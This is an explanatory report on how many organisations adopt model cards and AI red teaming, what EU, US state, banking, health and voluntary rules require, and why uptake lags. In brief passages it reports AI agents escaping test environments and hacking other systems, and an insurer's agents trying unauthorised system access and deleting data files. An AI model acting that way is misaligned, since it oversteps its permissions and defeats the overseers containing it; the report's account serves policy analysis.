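The nearest figure for documentation comes from *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025), a survey of more than 400 governance, risk and compliance professionals by AuditBoard, which sells software for such work. A quarter said their organisations maintained model documentation, 44% said theirs carried out AI risk assessments, and 40% said theirs evaluated models from other companies. So risk assessment was more common than documentation in practice too. AuditBoard treats documentation as a basic step that companies have skipped before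 taking harder ones. This may be unfair to companies that buy all their AI, which would naturally start by evaluating other companies' models.

Applause's 2025 survey gives a higher figure for red teaming. Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports that a third of organisations used "rigorous testing practices like red teaming", but ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* reports that the same third used "adequate testing practices". Neither wording gives the share that did red teaming specifically. insideHPC's *Survey* (2025) explains that the sample of more than 4,400 included consumers as well as developers and testers, and consumers can't know how a company tests its products.

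In its 2026 survey, Applause asked who mainly carried out red teaming or safety evaluations. 607 people answered, about half as many as answered most other questions. Some of the others may have skipped the question because their organisations did neither. Applause adds that some teams leave this work to the original developers, who are likely to miss the same problems they missed the first time.

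Other recent surveys had similar results but give no usable figure for either practice. HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming, surveyed 303 security leaders for *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* (2026). Almost all reported running more AI systems than a year before, but fewer reported formally testing most of them. Reuel and colleagues, three of them at Stanford University and four at the consultancy Accenture, asked about many measures, including red teaming and documentation. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The average was about 35, meaning that a typical organisation had fully introduced roughly a third of the measures relevant to the risks it had identified.

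The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security specialists, found that 61% of practitioners used AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. They used AI to help them attack systems of all kinds, so the increase doesn't show that more organisations are testing their own AI systems.

The British figures can't be combined with AuditBoard's to show how many of the people who know a practice go on to use it. The British survey asked business leaders what they had heard of, while AuditBoard's asked governance professionals what their organisations did. "Model documentation" also covers far more than model cards. Dividing use by awareness gives 45% for risk assessment (44% divided by 98%) and 68% for model documentation and model cards (25% divided by 37%). These results would mean that managers who have heard of model cards are much more likely to adopt them than managers who have heard of risk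 assessment are to adopt that, which is hard to believe.

Even within one survey, executives and practitioners can answer the same question differently. Half of the 57 senior security executives in the SANS survey said that their organisations had a formal AI risk programme, but only 36% of the 536 practitioners did, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. Part of the difference could be chance, because the survey included so few executives. But programmes that exist mainly in policy documents would also produce this pattern. The surveys by IANS and by Reuel and colleagues asked only senior people, so they could not show such a gap.

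How each survey defines use matters as much. A bank that had red-teamed only its customer assistant could answer yes in the IANS survey, but it would have scored zero for red teaming under the method of Reuel and colleagues, who gave credit only to organisations that required a measure for all relevant systems. A reasonable estimate is that about one in six large organisations red-teams its AI regularly and perhaps three in ten have tried something similar. The estimate for model cards is much weaker, because AuditBoard's figure of one quarter includes internal records that customers never see.

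None of the published figures for red teaming or documentation separates companies that build AI products from those that only use them. The estate agent that uses an off-the-shelf letter writer would count among the three quarters without model documentation, although it has no model to document. So would a bank that launched a customer chatbot without either practice, even though its customers would have much more reason to worry.

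## What laws, standards and contracts require

A British bank that launched a customer chatbot without writing a model card or red teaming it would probably not break any law on AI. Lawmakers have put the strictest duties on the few companies that develop the largest models. Banks and hospitals must also follow the rules for their sectors. Other companies mainly face voluntary standards and the demands of their customers or insurers.

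### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built on them. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model enough to understand what it can and can't do. It only has to give the public a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform these companies unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

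Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex to the Act gives red teaming as an example of such testing. The Act mentions model cards only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage that encourages open-source developers to use them. Developers must therefore document much of what a model card contains, but the Act doesn't require them to produce one.

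Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. For a systemic-risk model, the developer also sends the AI Office a report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The code normally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

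Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Act would not apply to some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

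The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates, affect many more companies. Providers of these systems must give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These instructions resemble a model card with disaggregated results. Providers must also test their systems and protect them against attacks, though the Act doesn't specify red teaming here.

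These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in some cases. This may help developers who can't break down results by group because they don't know which groups people belong to.

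A system that decides who gets a loan is high-risk, but a chatbot that answers questions about accounts probably isn't. A bank that builds a chatbot for customers in the EU must still make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a transparency report when or before they release a new or substantially modified model, as the law firm Steptoe explains, though they may redact trade secrets and sensitive information. The basic report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

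SB 53 lets a developer publish the information it requires in "a system card or model card", so a careful developer may not need a new document. The law doesn't require red teaming, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. However, the law makes it riskier to publish a card late. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model to the public. Doing the same with a frontier model today would probably break the law, even if Google called the release "experimental".

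Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a news organisation.

The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also exempted false or misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, so California's law depends much more on developers' concern for their reputations.

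SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On that basis, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The allegation does not appear to have led to a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incident reports. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

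Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and ignore it, but it will be less useful for judging whether the framework was strict enough, unless auditors have outside criteria to apply.

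### Federal testing before release

The US has no equivalent federal law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice.

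A developer whose product the government has just withdrawn probably won't treat the next request as optional. But customers learn almost nothing from the government's tests. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Buyers can't tell which tests the government ran or what result would have stopped a release.

### Banks

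In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, which then mostly meant statistical models for lending and trading. They expected banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it was weak. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who were independent of the model's developers. These reviewers check the model's data, assumptions and results, which a bank can arrange without red teaming.

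American regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents. American banks therefore have clearer guidance for their credit models than for their chatbots, although chatbots are harder to test. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected certain banks to document their models and have them independently validated. These supervisory expectations carry no fixed fine, but supervisors see a bank's records and can demand changes, which may worry the bank more than a fine would.

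In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, with 12 practices for financial institutions. Under the draft, an institution would document each use of AI throughout its life, including approved and prohibited applications, data sources, limitations, test findings and who is responsible. It would also keep relevant information from suppliers, and a footnote gives "model or system cards" as an example. Audit and testing would stay separate from the development team. For generative AI, institutions might also record each version of the standing instructions so that they can return to an earlier one.

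According to the draft, some large banks keep all this in a central inventory that tracks approvals and shows which models depend on each other, while some banks that use less AI keep it in spreadsheets. Some banks also approve individual AI agents for defined tasks and record those limits. A bank that has approved an agent to read account data could then reuse it in several products, but not to move money.

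The FSB published the final version on October 15, with additions on documentation, AI agents and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study of a large life insurer that found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated. The agents tried to access systems without permission, and one tried to delete data files.

No institution has to follow the FSB's practices. The FSB stresses that they aren't an international standard, and smaller institutions may adopt only the relevant ones. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), which is plausible because the FSB's members are financial authorities. The FSB (2026) also says it did not write the practices to address the newest risks from frontier models.

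### Hospitals and the American "model card" rule

The nearest thing to a compulsory model card for ordinary software came from American health care. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health record software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply with it, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performs. Developers also had to say whether an outside party had tested it, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. The software's users could see the attributes, but the general public could not.

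Certification is voluntary, and a developer that broke the rules risked losing it. The rule applied only to software companies, but certified software had reached 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A team at Duke University had written a one-page "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, its sepsis prediction model, and later revised the format to fit the rule, as DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains.

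In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule called HTI-5 that removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. Until then, the old requirement still formally applies.

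Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance was expensive enough to discourage investment, and other federal rules already covered safety and discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety.

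That is a good reply to ONC's first reason, because the committee that bought the sepsis alert has time to read about training data even if a doctor on a night shift doesn't. The cost argument is also hard to assess. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but doesn't show how much of that comes from the model cards. The total covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, which leaves the rule against discrimination as the only other federal rule that covers them.

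Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they require it at purchase and with every update, and that they record how often staff override a tool. It cites a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A model card written before launch could not have included that figure, so there is good reason to keep records of use as well as ask for a card.

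### Standards and voluntary schemes

Companies outside these sectors often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside body can certify a company against it. The standard includes controls for testing AI systems, documenting them and informing users, though a company may leave out a control if it justifies doing so. It doesn't specifically require model cards or red teaming. A certificate therefore shows a buyer that the company has a process for managing AI, but not whether anyone has red teamed the product.

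NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a reason to follow that advice. A company accused of violating the law can defend itself by showing that it discovered the problem through its own testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". This doesn't require anyone to do red teaming, but it reduces companies' fear that red teaming will only produce evidence against them.

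A standard for red teaming would help buyers compare exercises. ISO and IEC have started work on one as part of their 42119 series on testing AI. Until a standard is finished, anything from an afternoon of typing prompts to months of expert work could satisfy a contract that asks only for "red teaming".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Organisations use its form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, to report how they find risks, with separate boxes for internal red teaming and independent third-party red teaming. A follow-up question covers whether a national AI safety institute took part. Organisations also describe who decides on a release and what evidence that person needs, and these answers may be more informative than ticked boxes.

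The form's definitions make the boxes less useful. The form defines red teaming as imitating an attack on an organisation's security, so a company that has tested only its computer network might tick the box without trying to get a harmful answer from its chatbot. "Model cards" appear in a question about protecting copyright, as a way to disclose training data and model limitations. A company could publish model cards for its customers and not think to mention them there.

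### Buyers, insurers and investors

The clearest purchasing requirement comes from the US government. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain several things from suppliers of large language models, including an acceptable use policy, a way for users to report bad outputs, and "model, system, and/or data cards". A supplier that wants federal business therefore has to write a card even if no law requires one, and it may lose the contract if it can't provide one. Private customers may benefit too, because the supplier can easily give them the same card.

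Insurers could demand red-team reports, as they ask about locks and fire alarms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has published AIUC-1, an insurance-linked standard for AI agents that requires regular adversarial testing by outsiders. Insurance tied to such standards remains a small part of the market. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no need to inspect it, so these exclusions give companies no insurance-related reason to document or test their products.

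Investors' agreements are rarely public, and nobody seems to have counted how many commercial contracts require model documentation or red teaming. The organisations in AuditBoard's survey that evaluated other companies' models presumably asked their suppliers for something, perhaps a model card, a security questionnaire or a phone call, but many may have asked without putting anything in the contract. A small buyer has little power to change a large supplier's standard terms and may have to accept the documents the supplier already publishes.

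### Who has to do what

The clearest mentions of the two practices by name are these:

| Instrument | Practice named | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for systemic-risk models | Adversarial testing, with red teaming as an example | Binding on developers |
| California's SB 53 | System or model card | The report is compulsory, the format optional |
| US federal purchasing policy | Model, system or data cards | Binding on agencies, and on suppliers through contracts |
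| Texas's AI law | Red-team testing | Supports a legal defence |
| FSB's draft practices | Model or system cards from suppliers | Voluntary |
| NIST's supplement on generative AI | Red teaming | Voluntary |
| OECD's reporting form | Both | Voluntary |

Only the EU makes adversarial testing a general legal duty for developers, and the duty applies only to the largest models. Where model cards are compulsory, the rules usually specify what a developer must disclose but let the developer choose the format.

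Under these instruments, an estate agent that uses an off-the-shelf AI tool to write letters does not have to write a model card or commission a red team. The same is true of a shop that builds a customer chatbot on a bought model, unless it sells the chatbot to a buyer that asks for a model card or red teaming. From December 2027, a company that supplies software for screening job applicants in the EU will have to give employers most of the information that belongs on a model card, but hiring a red team will still be optional.

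## Why uptake lags behind established assurance processes

Model documentation and red teaming lag behind established assurance processes in both awareness and use. In the British survey, at least 94% of business leaders knew of each established process, but only 37% knew of model cards and 35% of red teaming. The gap in use is smaller, because many organisations don't apply established processes to AI either. Fewer than half of those in AuditBoard's survey assessed their AI risks. An obscure name could explain low awareness of red teaming, but not why managers who know it well decide against it.

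None of these surveys asked people why they didn't use model cards or red teaming. The evidence comes from interviews and from questions about AI assurance in general, so any estimate of how much each cause contributes is rough.

### Building on work that firms already do

A firm with a risk register can add AI to it without creating a new job, budget or form, because somebody already owns the register and reports on it to the board. Before a firm can red-team a chatbot, it has to decide who will do the work, who will pay and who may stop the launch. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* notes that no single rule determines who in an organisation is responsible for AI assurance. Many organisations spread the responsibility across their risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams.

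The interviews in the British study support this explanation. According to DSIT, some leaders in the automated-vehicle industry knew about AI assurance because their companies already had safety assurance for vehicle testing. Finance leaders preferred to fit AI into their existing risk management. One banker told Houghton and King that "AI risk management" felt "hugely right to us as a bank" but that "AI assurance" was "too woolly".

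Recruitment firms had less to build on. CDEI's *Industry temperature check*, a 2022 report by the government unit that later commissioned the British survey, found that many bought their AI tools, had few experts of their own and might assume that the supplier had done the necessary checks. Yet one recruitment leader in the later interviews wanted to ask about any AI tool, "does it work in the same way for all users?" A model card that reports results separately for different groups is meant to answer that question.

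Banks already validate their models and commission penetration tests, so model documentation and red teaming should be familiar to them. But when CDEI asked people about the most pressing barriers in their sector, lack of awareness of assurance techniques was a high priority in finance, a medium one in recruitment and a low one in the vehicle industry. Only 41 people answered, so a few different answers could have changed the order. Some finance participants also thought their existing techniques might be adequate for AI. That is reasonable for a credit model that independent staff already document and test, but less so for a chatbot that customers can try to trick.

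Bias audits allow a rough estimate of how much continuity with established processes matters, because they are also less established than risk assessment or performance testing. Since 62% of leaders knew of them, being outside those processes might account for about 32 percentage points of the gap in familiarity (94 minus 62). The remaining 25 to 27 points, which separate bias audits from model cards and red teaming, need a different explanation.

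Managers seem to recognise the processes they come across in their own work, and a process's age alone doesn't make it familiar. Manufacturers have carried out conformity assessments for decades, but the term was no better known than "bias audit".

### Unfamiliar names

A manager can roughly guess what a bias audit involves, but "model card" gives few clues and "red teaming" sounds like a military exercise. When Houghton and King asked what made AI assurance terminology hard to understand, 31% of respondents cited the lack of international standardisation, 26% the lack of clear definitions in Britain and 26% limited understanding within their own organisation. Only 6% saw no barrier. The question was about understanding terminology, so the answers don't show how many firms would start red teaming if the definitions were agreed.

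Even familiar words caused confusion. Half of the respondents thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. One said that a third party does an audit, while a company can do its own testing and assessment. A vehicle developer thought the vocabulary was lacking but raised a deeper problem, asking "how much evidence is enough evidence?" Even if everyone agreed on definitions, someone would still have to set that threshold.

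Some firms may already document or red-team their models under another name, such as a validation report or a penetration test. But in IANS's survey, at most 13% of organisations had tested their AI adversarially without counting it as AI-specific red teaming. AuditBoard's survey asked about "model documentation", a term that covers most other names for a model card.

Vocabulary could therefore explain much of the roughly 25-point gap between bias audits and the two newer practices, but little of the gap in use, because a firm that learns the term "red teaming" still has to pay for the work.

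### Buying instead of building

Most firms that use AI didn't make it. For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Of these, 16% used AI and another 5% planned to. Among the businesses using or planning to use AI, 65% intended to invest in off-the-shelf applications over the next 12 months and 22% in bespoke systems. Respondents could choose several answers. As a share of all businesses, those planning bespoke systems come to about

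22% × 21% ≈ 4.6%,

or fewer than one in twenty. Of the firms already using AI to process or write text, 71% had bought it ready-made and 14% had developed it or adapted existing software themselves.

A company that buys a finished product has no model of its own to document and may not have permission to attack the product. In follow-up interviews, organisations were often unclear about which technology their AI tools used. They can still assess a tool's risks, because that mostly requires knowing what staff will use it for. Position in the supply chain can therefore explain why firms do one kind of assurance and not another, which a general shortage of money or skill can't.

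Large firms build more of their own AI. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% planned to build applications or models with off-the-shelf tools and 39% planned bespoke systems. Some gave both answers, so the share planning to build something was between 46% and 85%. If AuditBoard's respondents were similar, between 15% and 54% of them would have had nothing of their own to document, which is between a fifth and nearly three quarters of the 75% without model documentation. The two surveys covered different organisations, but even the lower end of this range is a substantial part of the gap.

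The supply chain explains less about red teaming, because a shop that builds a chatbot on a bought model still has its own product to test. It also doesn't explain why so few leaders have heard of model cards, since the cards were meant to help buyers. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls procurement "one of the most consequential control points" because most organisations buy their AI. Buyers who assume the supplier has already checked everything have no reason to ask for a model card.

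### Skills, money and information

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey of business leaders, run with McKinsey, that covered several regions but not China. The main obstacles to responsible AI that respondents reported were gaps in knowledge (59%), tight budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%).

"Responsible AI" covers policies, risk assessments and much else besides model cards and red teaming. A firm without AI experts will struggle to assess an AI system's risks as well as to red-team it, so such obstacles help explain why all AI assurance is less common than it might be. They explain why model cards and red teaming lag behind established practices only to the extent that these two require more of the scarce resources, such as expertise. Red teaming probably does, because it needs people who can attack a model and others who can judge its answers.

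The UK government's 2025 roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to recruit staff with the right mix of skills. The firms train auditors themselves because existing courses cost too much or have little practical use. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, had issued any. A bank that wants to hire a red team therefore has trouble telling a good one from a bad one. It may sensibly refuse to pay a high price for any red team, which makes it harder for the good ones to stay in business.

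The tools can be unreliable too. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or included problematic metrics that could lead to harm.

Cost can explain why a small firm has no professional red team, but not why it has done no testing or documentation at all. Among British businesses using or planning to use AI that could estimate their AI spending in 2024, DSIT found a median of £2,000. Of those already using it, 27% had spent nothing. A firm with that budget won't pay specialists for several weeks of red teaming, but it could try something simpler. At the rates Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers in 2022, 520 attempts to make a chatbot misbehave would cost less than $1,000 in pay, though somebody would still have to design the exercise and judge the results. A small firm could also write a page documenting its own product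 in an afternoon.

Assessors also need information that firms are reluctant to give. According to the UK government, this is because firms worry about confidential data, put commercial delivery first or don't realise that their systems pose risks. Without clear guidance on what an assessor needs, they may also fear sharing too much. Some have no established way of recording information about their AI systems, which a model card would provide. Missing documentation makes outside testing harder, and firms have less reason to write documentation when few outsiders test their systems.

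These shortages probably explain more of the low use of red teaming than of the low use of model cards. They explain little about familiarity, since a manager can learn what a red team is without spending money.

### Who pays and who benefits

A company that documents or tests its model pays for the work, but much of the benefit may go to other people. Suppose a red-team exercise would cost a bank £40,000 and reduce the chance of a serious chatbot failure in the next year from 5% to 3%. A failure would cost the bank £1 million and its customers £2 million. The expected savings are

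for the bank: 2% × £1 million = £20,000

for the bank and its customers: 2% × £3 million = £60,000.

The exercise is worth doing overall, but the bank would lose £20,000 on it. If the bank had to compensate its customers in full, the exercise would save it £60,000, and it would have a good reason to go ahead. These figures are invented, but the problem is common. DSIT similarly notes that a company doing its own assurance may tolerate more or less risk than its users would, and so spend the wrong amount on assurance.

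A model card or a red-team report can harm the company that produces it. A customer's lawyer may use a recorded weakness to show that the company knew about it. Competitors may quote a poor score in their sales material, and a serious finding may delay a launch.

Large developers provide the clearest evidence that incentives matter, because they have the skills and money to test. Stanford HAI compared the benchmark results that developers published for seven leading models. Almost all the developers reported results on shared tests of capability, such as mathematics and coding, but most results for safety and responsible AI were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of those benchmarks. The developers do test for safety internally, so lack of ability can't be the main reason for the gaps. Publishing results on a shared test would let customers rank them, which could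 discourage them from doing so. Stanford HAI also gives a more innocent reason, that some qualities are hard to measure in the same way everywhere. For example, a good measure of fairness for a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic.

Most managers have also never seen the harm these practices are meant to prevent. In the same survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same as in 2024. The true figure may be higher, because an organisation that doesn't test its systems may not notice when they fail. But a manager asking for six weeks of red teaming may have no past failure to cite.

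Participants in CDEI's research strongly believed that assurance gives a company "a competitive edge" by building trust and protecting its reputation, but this works only if customers notice. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by brand, word of mouth and quality marks, and wanted details only for high-risk uses, so a 200-page system card won't do much to win their trust. Business customers are more likely to take notice. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, but it gives no figures, and techUK's members include companies that sell assurance.

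Most of the organisations in IANS's survey hadn't red-teamed their products, even privately. Fear of publicity can't fully explain this, because a company can red-team its product without publishing anything. Incentives probably best explain what large developers leave out of their documentation, but they matter much less for an estate agent that uses an off-the-shelf letter-writing tool and has nothing to publish.

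### How financial audit and penetration testing became routine

Established processes had the same problems with cost and incentives when they were new. In 1844, Parliament required newly registered British companies to appoint auditors, who didn't have to be accountants and were often shareholders. It dropped the requirement in 1856. The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878 after publishing false accounts for years, and the next year Parliament made audits compulsory for banks that registered with limited liability. The accountants' institute ICAEW received its royal charter in 1880. Parliament made audits compulsory again for companies in general in 1900, but the law didn't generally require auditors to have a professional qualification until the late 1940s.

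Lenders and investors wanted audits even where the law didn't require them. In the United States, many large listed companies already had their accounts audited before federal law made this compulsory in the 1930s. The law then extended the practice to companies that would have avoided it.

Penetration testing spread mainly through contracts. Teams working for the US military were attacking its computers by the early 1970s, but most businesses had no reason to copy them. In 2004, the big payment card companies issued a joint security standard that included a penetration test at least once a year. A business that refused to follow it risked fines or losing the ability to take cards. CREST, a British industry body founded in 2006, began to accredit testing firms and examine individual testers. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo advanced penetration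 tests, normally every three years.

| | Financial audit | Penetration testing | Model cards | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Most large companies | Some sectors, such as finance | A few large developers, who may choose another format | Developers of the largest models, in the EU |
| Customers who insist | Lenders and investors | Card companies and many business customers | US federal agencies and some other buyers | Some insurers and buyers |
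| Professional exams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agreed method | Detailed standards | Several established methods | Common headings but no common tests | Standard still in preparation |

Model cards and red teaming most obviously lack agreed methods, qualified assessors and customers who can insist on either practice. They are also young, with model cards dating only from 2019. Financial auditing took about a century to get from the first legal requirement for an audit to qualified auditors. AI assurance may not need as long, since AI developers can copy institutions that accountants and security testers had to invent.

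Legal requirements help explain why businesses know about and use established assurance processes. British law requires every employer to assess the risks to its workers, and those with five or more employees must record the main findings. This is probably one reason 98% of business leaders knew about risk assessment. In CDEI's research, participants called regulatory compliance a key driver of AI assurance, but they hesitated to pay for techniques that future rules might make irrelevant. Companies that had waited benefited when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

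The largest single cause of low use among companies that build AI products is probably that they aren't required to adopt these practices. American health care offers some support for this, because developers of certified record software had to supply what amounted to model cards until regulators decided to remove the rule. But Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of cards that no law required, so people also write them for other reasons. Legal requirements matter more for the sections that authors tend to leave empty.

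### Whether the practices reduce harm

Senior managers often want to see a return on investment before they fund AI assurance, according to CDEI. There are individual successes to show them, such as the repairs to Jigsaw's toxicity classifier and Microsoft's video-processing product. But no study seems to compare harm at organisations that use model documentation or red teaming with harm at similar organisations that don't.

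Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 8% of organisations have an AI incident each year, as in the survey by Stanford HAI, and red teaming halves that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.04² ≈ 550

organisations in each group, or 1,100 altogether. That is nearly ten times as many as IANS surveyed. Organisations that red-team would also notice more of their own failures, so a simple count of reported incidents could make red teaming look harmful.

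Lack of proof is a weak explanation for the gap in uptake. Parliament required audits without evidence from a controlled trial, and few managers could cite a trial that supports their risk register. Proof matters more when somebody challenges a practice. When American health regulators removed their model card rule, they could point to its cost, but its defenders had no figures on how much harm it had prevented.

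### What Britain is trying

The British government focuses mainly on skills, vocabulary and the quality of assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, it considered certifying assurance processes, accrediting assurance firms and building a profession, and chose the profession as the best first step. Certification had a discouraging precedent in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The government also worried that certifying a method for testing AI could suggest an expert consensus that doesn't exist. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* welcomes the roadmap's emphasis on independence, competence and ethics, which matches the accountants' own code.

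The BCS-led consortium started work nine months after the roadmap promised it. Its members include the national accreditation and standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year, it is supposed to produce the code of ethics, the skills framework, a registration process and a statement of the information assessors need from the firms they assess. BCS also lists recommendations on data standards and on how the profession might grow.

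According to techUK, the code, the skills framework and the information requirements were all still in progress in late September 2026. The government had also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement, set up to help deliver the fund's aims.

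It is too early to judge the plan's results, but the code is voluntary and nothing in the plan requires anyone to commission an assessment. A register of qualified assessors would therefore help a bank that already wants to hire a red team, but would give other banks no new reason to hire one. None of the first-year products specifically covers model cards or red teaming. The information requirements could still help both practices, since a firm that knows what an assessor will ask for can record it while building the system.

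The British study found broad support for the government's earlier idea of a terminology tool, but some leaders worried that firms would assume any technique it listed was compulsory. Firms would then probably use those techniques more, but with little thought about whether they suited the product.

### More paperwork or more safety

Critics could reasonably expect wider uptake to produce more documents without making anyone safer, and some figures from Stanford HAI are consistent with that concern. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. But the share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as "excellent" also fell, from 28% to 18%, and the share that said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. Organisations didn't feel better prepared as policies spread, though the policies may not have caused the decline.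 Organisations may have become more honest about their weaknesses, or faced harder incidents.

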